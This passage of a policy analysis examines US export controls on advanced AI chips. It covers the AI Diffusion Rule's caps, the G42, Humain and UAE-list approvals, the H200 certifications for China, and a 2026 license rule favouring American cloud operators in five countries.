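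Retiring chips in the United States has the opposite effect. Suppose the same company is at all three limits and switches off 200,000 H100 equivalents of old chips there, reducing its fleet to 800,000. Although no chips have moved, 62.5 percent of the fleet is now abroad, 31.25 percent is outside the allied group, and 8.75 percent is in the country that had 7 percent before.

It is unclear whether this would have broken the rule. Under Supplement No. 10, a company could not "transfer or install" more than the stated share, and a company that only retires chips at home does neither. But the supplement measured the 50 percent limit on fixed reporting dates, February 1 and August 1, which suggests that BIS meant to judge compliance by the share itself. The safest course would have been to install the new chips before removing the old ones. If the company had replaced the 200,000 with an equal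 number of chips twice as powerful, its fleet would have grown to the equivalent of 1.2 million of the old chips, and its limits would have risen.

A company could have moved chips from one country to another after giving BIS 60 days' notice. Selling them to a local buyer would have lowered the company's total but added to the buyer's computing power. BIS therefore required verifiable disposal procedures, so that retired chips would not put anyone over a cap.

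### Why BIS wanted caps

The White House wanted to keep "frontier training at home". Without a limit, cheap power and government incentives might draw the largest training clusters abroad. The 50 percent limit required every American UVEU to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. When BIS published the rule, it would have required little change from the industry as a whole. Harithas, using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that the United States already had more than half of the world's AI data center capacity, and that the United States and its 18 partners together had more than three quarters. The limits would mainly have prevented later shifts away from that distribution.

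Caps also limit the damage if controls fail in one place. If a government seized every data center in its territory, UVEUs that kept to the 7 percent limit would lose at most 7 percent of their fleets, individually and combined. But this protects the owners more than it limits the danger from the seized chips. If ten companies with a million H100 equivalents each built up to the limit in the same country, whoever seized the sites would have 700,000 H100 equivalents, far more than anyone needs to train a frontier model.

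The caps also gave companies a reason to accept the other conditions. BIS wrote that the country allocations would encourage buyers to qualify for VEU status. A Malaysian operator would have had little reason to replace its Chinese network equipment or vet its staff to American standards if it could buy unlimited chips under ordinary licenses, but without VEU status it could get only a share of 49,900 H100s. This incentive is probably the best argument for the country allocation, which was too large to prevent frontier training and too easy to supplement to limit a country's total computing power.

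BIS also argued that if the largest clusters and most advanced models spread in stages, the government and developers would have time to study the risks of each generation and prepare safeguards before it reached the rest of the world.

### Objections from industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association argued that caps would distort the market. It warned that exporters would apply early and for more than they needed, partly to shut out competitors, and that a single large cloud company could use up a country's entire allocation. The warning about early and excessive applications is persuasive, because BIS filled the allocations in order of approval. The warning about cloud companies applies less to the largest American ones, which could have obtained UVEU status so that their chips didn't count toward the country's allocation.

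The association had a stronger complaint about UVEUs, which was that the program appeared designed to create a global oligopoly of a few large cloud providers. The 7 percent limit supports this complaint, since it would have allowed a small provider so little computing power in each country that UVEU status would hardly have been worth the expense. The association also objected that BIS restricted growth abroad without helping companies build in the United States, where they would have had to add chips to stay within the limits.

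The equal allocations drew criticism too. India and Luxembourg would each have received 790 million TPP, although India has more than a billion people and Luxembourg fewer than a million. India could have received far more through several companies with NVEU status, whose allocations were separate, but only if BIS approved them. An allocation scaled to population or planned capacity would have been fairer, though BIS would have had to justify a different figure for each country.

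Some objections concerned how computing power was counted. A chip may cross several borders as a wafer, a die and a packaged product before anyone uses it. In the association's hypothetical example, BIS's due diligence rule for foundries would cause 0.9 million TPP of actual computing power to count as 2.7 million across three stages. Countries with large packaging industries could have exceeded their allocations without running any new data centers. A license exception for chip manufacturing would plausibly have excluded many of these shipments from the count, but it did not cover repair or refurbishment. The association also warned that replacing a failed chip one for one could use up part of the allocation. BIS could have fixed both problems by counting only chips installed in data centers.

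The association's broadest warning was that foreign customers would turn to other suppliers, and it cited Alibaba's and Huawei's expansion in cloud services abroad. In February 2025, Harithas doubted that China could soon fill the gap. Huawei's chips were one to two generations behind Nvidia's, and SemiAnalysis expected China to produce only 1.8 million of Huawei's leading AI chips by the end of 2025, most of which Chinese buyers would probably need. He took the longer-term risk more seriously, because countries that feel permanently restricted have a reason to invest in alternatives, even ones that are worse at first.

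### Objections from affected countries

Malaysia stood to lose the most from these limits. Harithas reports that the country's data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of that designed for advanced Nvidia chips. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so Malaysia's country allocation would have used only about 70 megawatts. Operators could have leased the remaining capacity to UVEUs, but UVEUs also had limits. Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which Harithas expected to exceed the company's 7 percent limit. Measured by cost, Oracle would have needed about $93 billion of comparable investment worldwide to stay within that limit.

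India, Indonesia and Brazil also had large projects at risk. A common reply was that most countries in the middle group would lose little because they had never been serious contenders in frontier AI. Harithas answered that forbidding a country to compete is very different from telling it that it is unlikely to win. He expected governments to accept the rule in public while looking for ways to depend less on the United States, perhaps by pooling resources to design simpler chips or by building on open models from China.

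Countries in the Middle East and Central Asia already needed a license for any advanced chip, so they would have gained faster access through the exemption and the allocation. The United Arab Emirates, which had spent months negotiating individual deals, was well placed to obtain NVEU status for its companies. Resentment was therefore likely to be strongest in countries that had faced no restrictions before, including NATO members on Russia's border.

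Diplomatic problems contributed to the end of the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS gave it up amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department's stated reasons included harm to diplomatic relations, burdens on companies, and damage to American innovation.

### What replaced the caps

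In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security returned to requiring licenses for particular destinations, without capping the total for each country. It still uses quantities for narrower purposes. Its remote access rule applies above 12 million TPP, a draft from March 2026 contained volume thresholds, and under the H200 rule shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of those to US customers, according to Pillsbury.

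The change has reversed how the rules treat many buyers in the five countries that BIS added to the license requirement. American companies are exempt there, subject to reporting, and face no percentage limit on their fleets. A Malaysian university could have bought about 1,700 H100s a year without a license under the AI Diffusion Rule, but now generally needs one even for a small order.

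## Conditions set by negotiation and by individual license

BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule two days before its compliance date. Since then, the United States has set most conditions on large chip exports one buyer at a time, through licenses and agreements with foreign governments, and has published very few of those conditions. The main exception is the H200 rule for China.

### Why BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule

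On May 13, 2025, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would rescind the rule and replace it later. It argued that the rule would have burdened companies, stifled innovation, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The diplomatic argument is easier to support because many NATO allies were in the middle group.

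Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who heads BIS, told officials not to enforce the rule. He promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" and keep it from adversaries, but the announcement included no criteria for deciding which countries or companies to trust.

BIS still had security concerns, and on the same day it issued guidance on smugglers' tactics, on Huawei's AI chips and on the use of American chips to train Chinese models. But it had dropped its only general list of what a foreign data center had to do to receive chips in large numbers, along with its export controls on model weights, which Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes as the first of their kind.

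The text stayed in the EAR for another 18 months, causing confusion about older requirements that the AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten. Wise explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* that the guidance of May 31, 2026, closed one resulting gap. For a year, an exporter could have argued that exports to a Chinese company's data center outside China no longer needed a license.

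### The approvals for G42 and Humain

The US Commerce Department gave the first large approvals for foreign companies under the new approach to G42 and Humain on November 19, 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). G42 is an AI company linked to the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and chaired by the country's national security adviser. Humain is its Saudi counterpart. According to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced chips. Business Recorder put the value of 35,000 such chips at about $1 billion.

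At the conversion rate Harithas uses, 35,000 GB300s have a combined TPP of about 2.1 billion, equal to about 132,000 H100s. That is 2.6 times what the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to a middle-group country for three years, and about a third more than an NVEU could have had in one country at the end of 2025. Running at 40 percent of full speed, the chips could complete 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold for a frontier model, in about 22 days.

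The licenses were small compared with what the buyers wanted. Humain said on the day of the approval that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so its license covered around 6 percent of them. This gives BIS leverage, because a company that needs many more licenses has a strong reason to keep to the terms of its first one.

The Commerce Department publicly described those terms as "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that both companies must meet. It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests officials had not settled all the details when they announced the approvals.

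Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that the approvals were part of wider agreements with the UAE and Saudi governments, which include terms against diverting technology to foreign adversaries. The people who described those agreements would not discuss the license conditions. G42 had earlier promised to divest from Huawei, and Humain had publicly vowed not to buy Huawei's equipment. BIS had recently approved chips for American companies' projects in the UAE, under conditions that Microsoft's president called "very strict". G42's conditions were probably at least as strict, because it is a foreign company with a history of Chinese suppliers, but no published document confirms this.

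Most of the information needed to judge the approvals is not public, including whether US officials may inspect the sites, which customers may rent the chips, whether the companies may train frontier models, and what BIS would do after a breach. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommends publishing the requirements so that other Gulf buyers know what to prepare for.

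As part of the diplomacy, the UAE had pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States, according to Hawkins. No public document makes the pledge a condition of G42's license, and the pledge does not control who uses the chips. It might deter misuse by the state, however, because a government with large American investments has more to lose from a dispute with Washington. Some national security officials in the Trump administration still warned that the Gulf states' continuing ties to Beijing could let China's military benefit from the equipment.

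### How the UAE's license requirement became a list of names

Eight months later, BIS stopped requiring licenses for G42 altogether. Its rule of July 10, 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), in the Federal Register, kept the license requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempted recipients on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR. The list contains:

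- the UAE's government agencies, including its armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or contractors
- G42 and Core42, its cloud computing company
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

BIS justified the change mainly by the UAE's value as an ally. It cited the country's export control system and the US export control officer stationed there, but also its investments in the United States and its part in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). An ally's help in a war is a good reason to reward it but weak evidence that a data center can keep out thieves or screen its customers.

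The rule sets no limit on the number of chips and adds no security conditions for the listed companies, but the EAR's general bans on military, weapons and Entity List users still apply. Humain, in Saudi Arabia, gained nothing from the rule. License conditions generally lapse with the license requirement, so G42's "rigorous security and reporting requirements" of November 2025 may have ended in July 2026. They would still apply if G42 or its government also accepted them in a separate agreement, which is plausible given how much diplomacy surrounded the approvals.

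G42's and Core42's places on the list expire on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, give the date as April 10, but the regulation has April 6. BIS wrote that the two companies will have to apply for approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. It did not define the phrase, which could mean incorporating in the United States, moving their headquarters there or having American owners. Each would affect security differently. For example, a company that moves its headquarters only on paper may keep the same managers, staff and customers.

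Other companies in the UAE can ask BIS to add them. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licenses and VEU requests, have no stated role. The process is therefore faster than ordinary licensing or a VEU request, but those departments might have objected on technical or military grounds.

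BIS also wrote that it "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company. BIS normally sets a review policy for a type of chip or a group of countries, and it published no security reason for giving one company its own. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a cryptocurrency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family to make a $2 billion investment. The investment does not prove that MGX bought favorable treatment. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned BIS's decision and called for the Commerce Secretary to testify.

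### A withdrawn draft and promises between governments

In March 2026 the Commerce Department considered returning to a general rule, but it withdrew its draft. The draft reportedly tied the requirements to the size of the order, with thresholds at about 1,000 and 200,000 GB300-class chips. The lower threshold equals about 3,800 H100s in computing power, more than twice the AI Diffusion Rule's yearly exemption for small orders. The upper one equals about 757,000 H100s, more than twice what an NVEU could have had in one country at the end of 2027. The G42 and Humain approvals would have fallen between the two thresholds.

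Tying conditions to order size makes sense because a few hundred chips at a university pose less risk than a cluster that can train a frontier model in days. Most buyers would also have known in advance what they had to do, and only the largest projects would have needed negotiation. But a buyer could have avoided the stricter conditions by splitting an order among subsidiaries or over several years, so BIS would have had to add up purchases by parent company, as it planned to do under the AI Diffusion Rule.

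The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, invites groups of US companies to propose packages of chips, models and services for foreign buyers. The government can support these packages with financing and diplomacy, but they must comply with export controls, so the program does not replace a license. In October 2025, Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade agreements with the United States that included general commitments to cooperate on export controls. Such commitments can help US officials obtain customs records or an investigation by local police, but they do not set rules for a particular data center. Malaysia's commitment also did not exempt it from the license requirement that BIS introduced in November 2026.

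### What exporters must certify under the H200 rule

China has no agreement like those with the Gulf states, and the conditions for its buyers are much clearer. In the H200 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed nine certifications that an exporter must provide with its application or promise to provide before export. Applications that meet this requirement get case-by-case review and can still be refused, while the rest face a presumption of denial.

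#### Performance and testing

The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is under both limits, with the same TPP as the H100 (15,832) but faster memory (4,800 gigabytes per second). AMD's MI325X is close to both, at about 20,900 TPP and 6,000 gigabytes per second, so BIS appears to have set the limits just above that chip. A GB300, at roughly 60,000 TPP, far exceeds the TPP limit. The bandwidth figure includes memory outside the chip's package, so a manufacturer can't get under the limit by moving some of the memory off the package.

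The exporter must also report the speed of the chip's connections to other chips, the amount of memory in its package and its peak power use, and explain any changes since the product's launch. An independent laboratory must check the specifications before each shipment leaves the United States. The laboratory may test a sample if it, not the exporter, chooses the chips. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in any party to the deal beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters that use it then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

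This is probably the most reliable part of the rule, because a laboratory can measure a chip's speed. It guards against an exporter shipping a more powerful chip under the H200's name or modifying the product after approval, but it cannot show where the chips are a year later.

Testing is part of the reason that H200s made in Taiwan have to cross the Pacific twice to reach China. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, and chips sent to China directly from Taiwan still face a presumption of denial. On the way, the chips incur a 25 percent US tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The tariff raises revenue and makes the chips more expensive for Chinese buyers, but it does not reduce the risk from any chip that arrives.

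#### Supply for American customers

To protect American buyers, the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any existing or new US order for any of its advanced chips, or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users.

This test is very demanding if read literally. The H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips come from closely related manufacturing processes at TSMC. In August 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's growth would be "a lot higher" without constraints, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia may have satisfied BIS by pointing to chips already in stock or to bottlenecks elsewhere in its supply chain, but the supporting data are confidential.

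The other certification caps each product's total TPP exported to China and Macau at 50 percent of the total TPP shipped to customers for use in the United States, counted from the product's launch to the date of the application. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to shipments instead of TPP, but the two measures are equivalent for a single model. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to US customers when it applied, it could export up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

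As a useful side effect, the cap prevents a manufacturer from designing a chip just below the performance limits and selling it only in China, because shipments there cannot exceed half of the product's US shipments. The cap is less convincing as a security limit because it depends on US shipments rather than on how much computing power would be dangerous in China, and each new product that qualifies would add its own 50 percent allowance.

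#### Users and security at the site

The remaining certifications concern the people who will use the chips:

- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and no party on the Entity List or other specified lists takes part in the deal or gets remote access.
- The recipient describes how it checks its customers' identities.
- The exporter lists intended rental customers that are located in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parents have their headquarters there.
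- A recipient that rents out the chips will not pass on model weights trained on them to users it has not disclosed, or without BIS's permission, and will not give barred parties remote access to algorithms trained on them.
- The exporter describes the site's physical security.

A Chinese cloud company's list of rental customers would include almost all of its customers. Alibaba could hardly name every business that might rent an H200 over the next four years, so in practice it would have to reserve the chips for itself or for a limited group of customers. This may be what BIS wanted. But the list covers "intended" users at the time of the application, and the certification sets no schedule for updating it.

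BIS set no minimum standard for identity checks or physical security. The rule's introduction calls for "rigorous" screening, but the regulation itself requires only a description, which reviewers then judge. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required approved data centers to meet FedRAMP High. The certifications also do not require regular reports after delivery or give US officials a right to enter the site, although BIS could add both conditions to a particular license. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. It can check Nvidia's US sales figures fairly easily, but it would find it much harder to check who is using a server in Hangzhou.

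The rule also treats a Chinese company differently depending on where it builds. ByteDance can get case-by-case review for H200s in Beijing, but H200s for its data center in Malaysia would face a presumption of denial. BIS may have wanted to keep Chinese companies from building up capacity abroad, where they might use it alongside better chips. But US officials can probably inspect a site in Malaysia more easily than one in China, so the rule favors the location where compliance is harder to verify.

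### What BIS licensed and what Nvidia shipped

The United States granted its first license for "small amounts" of H200s to particular Chinese customers in February 2026, according to an Nvidia filing described in a news report on LexisNexis. By mid-May it had cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* adds that Lenovo and Foxconn received licenses as distributors.

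If all ten had bought the maximum, they would have received 750,000 H200s, with 5.7 times the computing power of the chips approved for G42. Under the 50 percent cap, Nvidia would first have had to ship at least 1.5 million H200s to US customers.

None of the chips had arrived by then, because the Chinese government was holding them back. In January, Beijing had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, but it had not yet settled the conditions. One person quoted in The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200* called the licenses too restrictive and said that customers were not yet placing orders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in May that Beijing was blocking purchases to protect its own chip industry. Buyers therefore had to satisfy both Washington, which worried about what China would do with the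 chips, and Beijing, which worried about depending on them.

Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that the number of licensed buyers kept growing but deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. Nvidia shipped its first H200s under the scheme in the quarter ending July 26, and they made up less than 1 percent of that quarter's $89 billion in data center revenue. In the next quarter, ending October 25, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips.

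AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported in early November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in storage in Hong Kong. Nvidia cannot have booked most of them as licensed sales, because its licensed revenue over the two quarters was below $3.3 billion. Spread over 600,000 chips, that would be under $5,500 each, a small fraction of their usual price. Perhaps the buyers pay only when the chips reach the mainland.

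The stockpiled chips have left the United States for a controlled destination but have not reached the data centers whose guards and customer checks were described in the license applications. A warehouse of valuable chips with no delivery date is an obvious target for smugglers, even if every license is in order.

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, notes that Nvidia also left these sales out of its forecast. The H200 rule's conditions have therefore been tested only briefly, on a modest number of chips, and Beijing's import policy limited the quantity more than BIS's rules did.

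### Published rules compared with negotiated terms

| | G42 and Humain, November 2025 | UAE list, July 2026 | H200 rule, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can receive chips | Two named companies | UAE agencies and ten named companies, eight of them American | Buyers in China and Macau that BIS licenses |
| Quantity | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents each | No published limit | Half of US shipments of the same product |
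| Security conditions | Confidential | None beyond general bans on users and uses | Nine published certifications; licenses confidential |
| Role of the foreign government | Agreement with the United States | Agreement with the United States | None in the rule, but Beijing controls imports |

When BIS publishes its conditions, outsiders can find the gaps. Anyone can see that the H200 rule sets no standard for physical security and press BIS to add one, but nobody outside the negotiations can do the same for G42's license. Officials have reasons for secrecy, since a description of a site's guards and login controls would help a thief, and a buyer who knows exactly what the previous buyer accepted will offer no more. These reasons justify withholding the details but not the main terms. For example, BIS could disclose whether its officials may inspect G42's data centers without making the sites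 less secure.

Negotiation also favors buyers with money and political access. G42 and Humain are different companies in different countries, yet they received identical quantities, which suggests that diplomacy determined the number more than any assessment of their sites. A small operator in Kenya with excellent security cannot offer a trillion-dollar pledge. Defenders of negotiation can answer that uniform rules are also unfair, as when the AI Diffusion Rule gave India and Luxembourg the same allocation, and that a company with G42's history needs conditions that would be pointless for others. These are good reasons to add conditions case by case, but not to exempt favored companies from a common minimum.

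Negotiation took months, but less time than writing new general rules. The United States and the UAE agreed on technology cooperation in May 2025, and G42 got its approval six months later. BIS took 18 months to formally replace the AI Diffusion Rule, so a Gulf company that waited for new general rules would have waited three times as long. The advantage shifts toward general rules as the number of buyers grows, because each new negotiation takes up the time of the same senior officials, while a published rule takes little extra work to apply to each additional applicant.

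A license condition has the same legal force whether BIS copied it from a rule or negotiated it. If the UAE invested less than it had pledged outside the license, BIS could not fine anyone, though it could refuse the next license. But only an agreement with a government can oblige that government to admit inspectors or refrain from seizing a site. The H200 certifications bind companies and place no such obligations on a government, which is a serious weakness in a country where the state can override any company's promise.

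There is little evidence for the usual claim by supporters of published rules that such rules last longer than negotiated terms, a concern for investors in data centers meant to run for decades. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule after four months, and it issued both the H200 rule and the UAE list without first inviting public comment. Negotiated terms have been no steadier. G42 went from needing a license to needing none within eight months, and it may need one again in April 2027. Congress could make some conditions more durable by writing them into a statute, but they would then be slow to change when chips improve.

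BIS could combine the two methods by publishing minimum conditions for all large sites and negotiating only additional ones, as the drafted NVEU procedure would have allowed. Companies would know most of the requirements before they invested, and BIS could still impose special terms on a risky applicant. The government would lose some flexibility, because each time it waived a published minimum for an important ally, other buyers could demand the same waiver.

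## US cloud companies as operators of chips abroad

US policy has changed several times since January 2025 but has continued to favor American companies as owners or operators of chips abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule, the UAE list of July 2026 and the November 2026 license requirement for five countries each set easier terms for these companies than for most foreign ones.

### Why the United States prefers American operators

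If chips disappear from a data center that Microsoft runs in Abu Dhabi, US investigators can demand records from its US headquarters, fine the company, or prosecute managers who knew about the disappearance. If an Emirati company runs the data center, US investigators need help from the Emirati authorities, or they can threaten to cut the company off from American goods.

An American cloud company that builds in dozens of countries also keeps needing BIS approval for new chips, so a breach in one country can lead BIS to refuse it licenses in others. This threat is limited because the US government relies on a few large cloud providers. BIS is very unlikely to cut Microsoft off from American technology altogether, and much more likely to fine it or refuse it a particular license.

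Large cloud companies already check their customers' identities, vet employees and log who uses their systems, because banks and government agencies expect it. Microsoft largely credits its first UAE licenses to its work to meet their cybersecurity and national security conditions. Its president, Brad Smith, predicted in Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) that other large American cloud companies would expand in the UAE after similar work.

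The preference also has a commercial purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November 2026 rule, describes the United States as committed to promoting American technology worldwide. An American cloud company in Jakarta sells American software and AI models along with computing time, and that would be a reason to favor it even if its data center were no safer than a local one. According to the press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, so the exemption for American companies is not purely BIS's technical judgment about security.

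### Which roles give real control

Several companies can share the work of running a data center, as the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in its public answers on the AI Diffusion Rule. Each company can prevent some problems and cause others, depending on its role.

| Role | What the company can do | What it may be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | Cut the power, refuse entry, end the lease | Log in to the servers |
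| Owner of the chips | Sell or move the chips, replace the operator | Notice theft or misuse at a site that others run |
| Physical security | Decide which people and equipment go in and out | See what the chips are computing |
| System administration | Create accounts, read logs, copy data, stop a customer's work | Stop someone from carrying out a server |
| Customer relations | Identify customers, refuse or drop them | Check what customers do without the administrators' help |

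Physical security and system administration give the most immediate control over the chips. Guards and technicians can stop a smuggler from removing chips, or help one do it. Administrators can block an unapproved customer from logging in, or open an account under a false name. The chips' owner has the legal right to replace any of these staff, but that right helps little if the owner learns of a problem months later. Owning the building matters least in normal operation but much more in a dispute, when the landlord could lock out the tenant.

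Customer relations matter because sales staff know who negotiated the contract and who pays, while an administrator sees only an account name and a workload. If a local partner handles sales and passes on only account names, an American administrator can run the system correctly and still serve a customer that BIS would have refused.

A rule based on where the chips' owner is headquartered can favor data centers where Americans have less control over who uses the chips. For example, an American company could own the chips in a Malaysian data center but hire a local contractor to guard the building, administer the servers and sell the computing time. The rule would favor that data center over one where a Malaysian company owns the chips but an American cloud company, working from the United States, administers them and screens the customers.

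System administration is also easier to keep under American control than physical security, because administrators can work from another country. Replacing failed parts and letting in electricians require someone on site. An American company can send its own employees to do some of this, but a large data center will almost always need local workers too.

### Microsoft's chips and its agreement with G42

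Microsoft is the best-documented example of an American company placing advanced chips in a country where BIS required licenses. Under the Biden administration, it obtained licenses that let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025, the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, in the form of GB300s. Microsoft disclosed these figures that November.

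The A100 dates from 2020 and has a TPP of 4,992, so license totals given in A100 equivalents need converting to compare them with newer chips. Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) put the second group of licenses at more than 60,000 chips, but if Microsoft measured equivalence by TPP, those licenses covered only about 5,000 GB300s. On that basis, the two groups together would allow about 409 million TPP, or 25,800 H100s, which is roughly half of the three-year country allocation in the AI Diffusion Rule.

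G42 received permission for up to 35,000 GB300s that November, about seven times as many as Microsoft had received in September. The advantage for American operators was thus mainly earlier approval rather than more chips. When Smith spoke to Semafor, G42 was still waiting for its licenses. Even Microsoft had nearly run out of computing capacity in the UAE before its approval arrived.

The two companies are also partners. In 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and Smith joined its board. Alongside the investment, they signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, Microsoft describes it as a binding framework between two private companies, which they developed in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. It requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards in these areas:

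- cybersecurity and physical security
- export controls and technology transfer
- data protection and responsible AI
- checks on customers' identities

Microsoft also consulted members of both parties in Congress and changed the agreement in response to their suggestions. It says it has built a compliance system based on industry practice and auditing standards. Separately, UAE officials guaranteed to the United States that American technology would not fall into the wrong hands, according to a commentator in The National's *UAE secures Nvidia GPUs* (2025).

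A contract between companies can be more detailed than a diplomatic promise, and it covers G42's own conduct, which a license held by Microsoft might not. But Microsoft would have to enforce it against a company that it partly owns and whose board includes Microsoft's president, in a country where Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029. Microsoft therefore has more reason to fix a problem quietly than to report it. An outside auditor who reported to both governments would make the agreement more credible, but in its description of the agreement, Microsoft mentions auditing standards without identifying who does the auditing or who reads the results.

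Microsoft also does not disclose who may enter the data centers, who guards them, or which employees can administer the servers. It refers to "our datacenters" and uses the chips to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, which suggests that it runs the systems itself. It also works with G42 to serve public and private organizations in the UAE, so G42 may have a considerable role in dealing with customers. The licenses probably settle some of these questions, but their conditions are confidential.

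The contract may have become more important since July 2026, because being on the UAE list has probably released Microsoft from the conditions of its earlier licenses. Unless Microsoft accepted the same safeguards in another agreement with the US government, the most detailed obligations still covering its Emirati sites may be the ones it negotiated with G42.

### The license requirement in five countries

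The November 2026 rule applies the preference to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to these countries or transfer chips within any of them. BIS reviews applications case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

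As Morrison Foerster describes the exemption, the ultimate consignee or the end user must have a US headquarters or an ultimate parent with one. The *ultimate consignee* is the party abroad that receives the goods, and the *end user* is the one that finally uses them. In Malaysia, the rule would work as follows:

| Recipient of the chips | License needed? |
|---|---|
| American cloud company, or its Malaysian subsidiary | No, if the exporter meets the reporting requirements |
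| Malaysian cloud company or university | Yes |
| Japanese cloud company | Yes |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, as before the rule |
| American cloud company that will provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Yes, under the separate control on remote access |
| Malaysian company buying used chips from an American one | Yes, for the transfer within Malaysia |

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the Japanese company could have applied for UVEU status and built in Malaysia with the same approval as an American competitor. Its exclusion now is hard to explain by security alone, because Japan is a close ally with its own export controls. However, BIS can still approve a Japanese company's application, and a single national test is simpler to apply.

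Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies must file monthly reports with BIS in return for the exemption. Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file them. The two accounts agree when an American cloud company ships servers to its own data center, since it is both exporter and recipient. They differ when the company buys from a server maker that ships directly to Malaysia, because under Morrison Foerster’s account the server maker would have to report.

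This difference affects how useful the reports are, because a server maker knows what it shipped and to which address, but can hardly know whether the chips are still there a year later or who administers them. Monthly reports also reach BIS after the shipment, whereas a license application lets officials object beforehand. But BIS has struggled with backlogs, and exempting the companies it knows best gives its staff more time to examine unfamiliar buyers.

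Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticizes the rule for not setting out the evidence of diversion risk for each of the five countries. The case for including Brazil is especially hard to assess because the best-known recent allegations concern Southeast Asia.

Those allegations involve Megaspeed, a cloud company headquartered in Singapore. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports that Megaspeed allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its regional subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections. At the FBI's request, Indonesian officials raided its Indonesian subsidiary's office and found unused server racks without the processors, which suggests nobody had ever installed the chips there.

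If the allegations are true, they support the exemption to some extent. A large American cloud company needs its chips for a real business and would take an enormous legal risk by emptying its own data centers. However, Megaspeed got its chips from an American supplier.

### Weak points in a headquarters test

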